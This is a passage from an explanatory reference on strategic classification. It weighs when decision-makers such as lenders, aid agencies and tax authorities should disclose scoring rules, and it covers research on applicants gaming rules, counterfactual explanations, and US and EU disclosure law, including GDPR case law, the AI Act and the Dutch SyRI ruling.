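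That result depends on applicants from 560 to 589 falsely believing that 590 will probably be enough. They pay to reach it and get nothing. Once they share their results, they will learn that 590 fails, and the lender will return to the result in the first row. The statement is literally true, but a regulator might reasonably call it misleading.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lender has to know what applicants believe, and different applicants may believe different things. People who understand the lender's aims may also be able to infer the rule from what it chooses to reveal. Even if the lender knows exactly what applicants believe, finding the best statement is computationally intractable in general, although Cohen and colleagues give a fast method for the case where applicants consider every rule on a list equally likely.

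They also proved more generally that, when a fixed cutoff is at or above the true standard, full disclosure leads to the fewest wrongful rejections of any policy, and saying nothing never leads to more wrongful approvals than full disclosure. An aid agency therefore has a reason to publish its cutoff if it mainly fears missing people in need, and a reason not to if it mainly fears false claims.

*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept equal shares of two groups. If the constraint is public, members of the advantaged group can exploit it, and the gap between the groups may end up larger than with no constraint. If it is secret, the model predicts that fewer qualified people get in and both groups spend more on changing their features. As a compromise, the paper proposes publishing a list of possible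 constraints without saying which one applies. Applicants in the model then learn the answer from repeated decisions, so the secrecy is temporary by design.

### Explanations as information for gaming

A decision-maker that never publishes its rule can still reveal it through explanations. A bank might show applicants anonymous examples of past successes and failures. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose publishing only examples far from the cutoff.

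With one feature the effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the highest score among the published rejections and b the lowest among the published approvals. An applicant who knows only that the cutoff is somewhere between them, and has a score x in that range, can raise her chance of approval by moving to y, where y is at most b, by

(y − x) / (b − a).

If the examples are at 600 and 640, moving from 610 to 630 adds 50%. If the bank removes the close cases and the nearest examples are at 580 and 660, the same move adds only 25%. Yan and Zhang assume that people don't bother to move below some level of confidence, so the bank can keep publishing examples as long as people stay below that level.

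Yan and Zhang tested this on credit data. For linear rules, removing a small share of the closest examples lowered people's certainty about the boundary, and removing more made little further difference. Neural networks were harder to protect. When the simulated applicants knew exactly how the bank had trained its network, some of them could still predict the boundary with high confidence. Removing examples worked better when they did not know this. The method is not guaranteed to work in general, and Yan and Zhang constructed cases in which removing examples makes people more certain.

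People near the cutoff have the most use for an explanation, but this method gives them the least information. Yan and Zhang found that it also affects some groups more than others. The method suits a bank that wants nobody to change their features. If the bank had raised its cutoff to 650, the method would keep creditworthy applicants from learning how much they need to change their features to pass, and the bank would make more errors than if it had been open about the rule.

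A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. Yan and Zhang consider it unusable when the aim is to prevent gaming, because it shows the applicant a point right at the decision boundary. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) instead expect people to follow such explanations, so they choose both the explanations and the decision rule on that basis. Finding the best set of explanations for a given rule is NP-hard, but their algorithms gave the decision-maker better results than several alternatives on lending and credit card data.

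The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the changes people make. Yan and Zhang point out that Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez treat every change as a real one. The woman with the toy scorecard could have reached the cutoff with either a clean payment record or a lower card balance. If the lender tells her she would have been approved with no late payments, she pays on time for two years. If it tells her she would have been approved with a lower balance, she may pay the card off for a week. Both explanations are true, but a lender that gives only the first tells her less that she can use to game the rule.

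Detection can make disclosure safer too. Barsotti, Kocer and Santos, in two 2022 papers listed in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), study explanations alongside the decision-maker's ability to detect faking and people's tendency to imitate one another. One paper's title refers to the benefits of detection and imitation. In the lending example, a disclosed cutoff of 600 lets in 50 bad risks if there is no detection. If the lender catches and rejects 40% of those who inflate their scores, trying is worth only 3 to them, so only the 30 bad risks with scores from 570 to 599 try, and 18 succeed. Good risks don't need to inflate their scores, so they lose nothing unless the lender accuses them by mistake. Imitation could help or hurt, depending on whether people copy someone who paid off her debts or someone who found a trick.

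### Simple rules that stay secret

A rule with a few readable features can still be secret, though people often confuse simplicity with disclosure. A secret rule with few features is probably easier to game than a secret rule with many.

A rule with few features takes fewer past decisions to work out. The toy scorecard has three features with two values each, so there are eight kinds of applicant, and someone who saw one decision for each kind would know how the lender decides every case. A rule with 34 yes-or-no features has about 17 billion combinations. People don't need to see them all if the rule is a weighted sum, but the number of cases they need still grows with the number of features. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, about 30 cases were enough for a single feature.

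Each feature also tends to matter more when a rule uses only a few, as comparing the toy scorecard with Indonesia's long questionnaire suggests.

But a short list is hard to guess if the features on it are unexpected. Wang and colleagues' applicants never find the employer's secret feature, because it could be any of a great many things. The difficulty of guessing it depends on how many features the employer might have used, not how many it did use. Any borrower, by contrast, would guess "late payments". The Kenyan rules were short too, yet people who had to guess them often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. They had a week and no past decisions to study. Borrowers who share their results for years would do better.

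Applicants can also guess a rule nearly correctly and still fail to game it, as happened to those who stopped just short of the cutoff. When the rule uses a single feature, an applicant knows which way to go and can overshoot to be safe, but when it uses many, she may overshoot on the wrong one.

No experiment appears to have varied simplicity and secrecy separately on real people, so the size of either effect is unknown. The theory suggests that choosing features that are hard to fake works better than making the rule more complicated. A complicated rule takes people longer to learn, but it also makes it harder for the decision-maker to see which features people are gaming.

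### When disclosure hurts, helps or changes little

The table compares disclosure with secrecy by how well the decision-maker does, since applicants' interests often differ.

| Effect of disclosure | Condition | Example or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts | People can fake the feature cheaply, and the rule makes no allowance for it | Announced cutoff of 600; standard rules in Kenya |
| Hurts | Disclosure ruins a useful feature, and nobody can afford to improve the causal one | Course that costs more than the contract pays, in Wang and colleagues' model |
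| Hurts | The decision-maker cares mostly about wrongful approvals, and uncertainty puts unqualified people off | Silence about a cutoff of 620, in Cohen and colleagues' model |
| Helps | Good applicants must change their features to pass a raised cutoff, and would otherwise misjudge it | Loan simulations by Ghalme and colleagues |
| Helps | Disclosure makes able people improve in a way that others can't afford to copy | Course that costs $5,000 or $12,000 |
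| Helps | The decision-maker cares mostly about wrongful rejections | Aid agency with a fixed cutoff |
| Changes little | People can't change the feature, or the change costs more than acceptance is worth | Height; moving house |
| Changes little | A causal feature already separates good applicants from the rest | Course that costs $1,000 or $12,000 |
| Changes little | People already know the rule almost exactly and allow a margin for error | Applicants with about 1,000 past cases each |

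## What the law makes decision-makers disclose, and how disclosure can be designed

Decision-makers can't always keep their methods secret, even when secrecy would make their decisions more accurate. American and European law mostly let a lender keep its formula secret, but require it to explain a refusal to the applicant. Online platforms in the EU have to publish the main factors in their rankings.

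### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, or tell her that she can ask. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender must give the main reasons, and they must be specific. It cannot just say that her score was too low. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be features that the system scored. One accepted way to choose them is to pick those on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

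The woman who applied for a car loan at the start of this reference would probably see "late payments" and "share of credit limit in use" listed as reasons, because she got the lower number of points for both. She would learn which features to improve but not by how much, because the lender does not have to reveal the points or the cutoff. It does not even have to explain how a feature counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

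Cofone and Strandburg contrast credit with employment and housing, where US law forbids decisions based on characteristics such as ethnicity or age but does not require decision-makers to disclose the criteria they use.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more kinds of decisions. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

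A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the bureau had reached that result, it claimed trade secrecy. It told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the bureau had to tell her much more: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers got the same value. The bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

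The CJEU held instead that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau actually applied, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. But the Vienna court could find it enough for the bureau to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

That is a counterfactual explanation, which Yan and Zhang rejected because it can show an applicant exactly how to reach the cutoff. The judges did not address gaming. A lender can therefore comply with the GDPR and keep its formula secret, yet still give a refused applicant the fact most useful for gaming the formula.

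A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because EU law requires a case-by-case decision.

A credit bureau has these duties even if the bank makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the same court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

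### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a similar right when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and education, and those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

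The right's start date is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

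On that reading, people have had the right since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't yet apply to anything. Courts may have to decide. The GDPR right doesn't depend on the answer, so people can already use it against fully automated decisions.

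### Ranking factors and manipulation

A 2019 EU regulation to protect businesses that sell through online platforms requires marketplaces and search engines to publish the main parameters behind their rankings and explain why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish their algorithms, or anything that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

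Under this rule, a hotel might learn that guest reviews and cancellations affect its position on a booking site, but not how the site detects fake reviews. The words "reasonable certainty" matter because someone might exploit almost any ranking factor. If the possibility of exploitation were enough, the exemption would cover almost everything the regulation requires platforms to disclose.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation, arguing that newer laws largely overlap with it. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms that recommend content to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters they use. It also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, so outsiders can check parts of a ranking system that the public never sees.

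### How public agencies use the gaming argument

Governments often cite gaming when they keep a model secret. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries outside the United States. One tax agency was willing to say which sectors and sizes of business it was modelling for fraud, but feared that its model would become less useful if the weights were public. A contractor worried that gangs might send nine people through an application process to find a loophole for the tenth.

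Some also worried about their own staff. One tax analyst told auditors what a model was predicting, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which kinds of business it covered. The analyst did not show them the risk indicators for individual businesses, in case they followed those instead of the model's results. Auditors also produce the data for the next model, so an auditor who looks only for what the model already predicts can make its errors permanent. Auditors paid according to the fraud they uncovered might also have a reason to let a small case grow before reporting it.

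The same analyst saw the value of transparency when the agency has to explain a decision to a taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal. An auditor who has never seen the indicators can hardly explain the decision.

Veale found that most of these fears did not come from experience with systems in use. The interviews date from late 2016, when many of the projects were new, so the lack of experience doesn't show that gaming was rare. The concern about staff was reasonable, since Colombian officials and the bank's loan officers did change data once they knew what would raise or lower a score. But disclosure can also be workable. The British and Dutch prison systems published the weights of models that predict reoffending, which can rely heavily on facts that a prisoner can no longer change, such as past convictions.

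The Dutch government's SyRI system combined several agencies' data on matters such as income, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behavior to them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

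The court found that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. Agencies had used it in poorer neighborhoods, and without seeing the indicators nobody could check whether it discriminated against their residents. The government did not appeal. The judgment shows that a plausible fear of gaming does not excuse an agency from letting someone check its model. It does not imply that every fraud model must be public, and independent review might have met part of the court's objection.

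### When a claim of gaming hides a weak rule

An agency or company that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy may have other reasons too. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others who cannot fully observe that person's actions. They treat decision-makers as agents of the public, including private lenders and employers to the extent that the law gives them public duties, such as not discriminating. A decision-maker that has built a careless or biased rule can hide this by keeping the rule secret, and gaming is a more acceptable excuse than lack of effort. An agency that has to serve everyone it approves may also prefer that applicants not learn how to qualify.

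They propose starting with the rule's error profile, which is how often it wrongly approves and wrongly rejects people in each social group. This shows how good the rule is without revealing how it works. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. A rule that is wrong about 10% of people may be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the total.

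The pattern of errors can also help a regulator judge a claim about gaming:

| Error profile | What Cofone and Strandburg conclude |
|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind | The rule is probably hard to game, so the decision-maker should normally disclose it |
| Many errors of both kinds | There is little accuracy to protect, so it should disclose |
| Many wrongful approvals, few wrongful rejections | It seems untroubled by the errors that gaming causes, so its claim is suspect |
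| Few wrongful approvals, many wrongful rejections | Its claim is more plausible, but many people also have errors to correct |
| More errors for one group than another | It should justify the difference, and may have to show an oversight body the details |

The first row is the weakest. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a rule that rarely makes mistakes usually measures something close to the real quality, which is hard to fake. But a rule can be accurate only because nobody has tried to game it yet, as with the ordinary regression in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues.

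Cofone and Strandburg recognize the problem in an example about a criminal gang. If only members use a certain hideout, police can identify them almost perfectly by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg consider such cases rare, but they may be common among machine-learned rules, because machine learning uses any feature that predicts the outcome, whatever the reason. A regulator should therefore also ask how easily people could change the features.

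Error rates may be hard to calculate, since a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that decision-makers can estimate these rates, for instance by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. Decision-makers can also report how many people they approved in each group, which doesn't require knowing who deserved approval. Having no idea how often an important rule is wrong is itself a reason for concern.

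They also maintain that publishing error rates raises no legitimate worry about gaming. This is nearly right, because an error rate doesn't show anyone which feature to change, but it may affect whether people try. If a tax agency disclosed that it misses nine evaders in ten, for example, people would learn that they could probably evade tax without being caught.

### Disclosure in stages, and what cannot be taken back

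Cofone and Strandburg would have decision-makers disclose the error profile first, and more only as needed. The public could learn the rule's objective and the sources of its data, which subjects can't change. If the error profile looked suspicious, the decision-maker would have to justify it, and disclose more if the justification was unconvincing. Details that people could exploit might go only to independent auditors, an expert agency, or a court that forbids the parties to pass them on. Selected researchers could test a model under similar restrictions.

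The best objection to this proposal is that outsiders may underestimate gaming, and nobody can take back a disclosure. People who have never run a benefit program may think about what applicants could fake and forget the officials who enter the data. In Colombia, for instance, officials received the poverty formula but the public did not. Even people who try to predict gaming do it poorly, as Björkegren and colleagues found when they asked people to guess how Kenyans would change their phone use.

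An agency can keep its weights secret and publish them later, but once it publishes them, it can't make people forget them. It can change the rule. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber, which kept updating its system after drivers shared online how to game it. But changing a rule takes work, and people may keep gaming the system anyway, as they did in Colombia.

Insiders, however, can overestimate the risk of gaming, as Veale's interviews suggest, and they have more reason to exaggerate it. Waiting also harms people whom a bad rule wrongly rejects, because they go on losing loans or benefits while it stays secret. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best available, when a more robust one would be too difficult or expensive to build. The reply therefore supports caution about disclosing the weights of features that people can easily fake, but gives little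 reason to hide error rates, objectives or data sources. Releasing those first leaves time to see how people respond.

### What each kind of disclosure gives a subject

Information that helps one applicant correct a mistake may help another game the rule. On the toy scorecard, the woman with 100 points needed 130. Suppose her credit file shows a late payment that never happened, and she receives a letter that lists "late payments" and "share of credit limit in use." She can then dispute the late payment, and the correction brings her to 130. Another applicant with the same score and letter did pay late, so he lowers his card balance for a week instead.

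The main options differ in how much they help each of them:

| What the decision-maker discloses | What it gives someone who wants to game | What it gives someone who wants to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | The features that hurt him most, though not always how far to move them | The records most worth checking |
| The list of features | Somewhere to start, but he may spend money on features that hardly matter | A way to check every relevant record and object to irrelevant features, but no sign of which ones hurt her |
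| The weights and cutoff | The cheapest route to approval | A way to recalculate her score and prove a mistake, if she can follow the formula |
| Full access for auditors only | Nothing, unless the details leak | Nothing directly, though auditors may find errors that affect many people |

Reasons are a good compromise for a single applicant because they show her the problem without revealing the whole rule. They protect the rule less well when many people compare their letters.

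Under the GDPR, a person can also ask for the data a company holds about her, which helps her correct errors and reveals very little about how the company makes decisions. The CJEU treats this right as separate from her right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision. If her file wrongly lists a March payment as late, she can have it corrected without learning whether it lowered her score by 3 points or 30. Someone whose file is accurate gets only a vague idea of what the company might be looking at.

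Publishing the weights, as SCHUFA does, makes most sense when people can't easily fake the features, or when good applicants need to know how much they must change their features to pass a raised cutoff. It also lets anyone find mistakes in the formula. Where the features are easy to fake, auditors can look for such mistakes without showing applicants the easiest way around the rule.

But auditors cannot replace the applicant. An auditor with the full model can discover that it rejects too many careful borrowers from one group, but will probably miss that one woman's bank recorded her payment on the wrong day. Auditors also have their own interests. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem, and recommend considering who funds the audits. A lender that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a mild report, and applicants who have never seen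 the rule will find it hard to tell whether the report is too mild.
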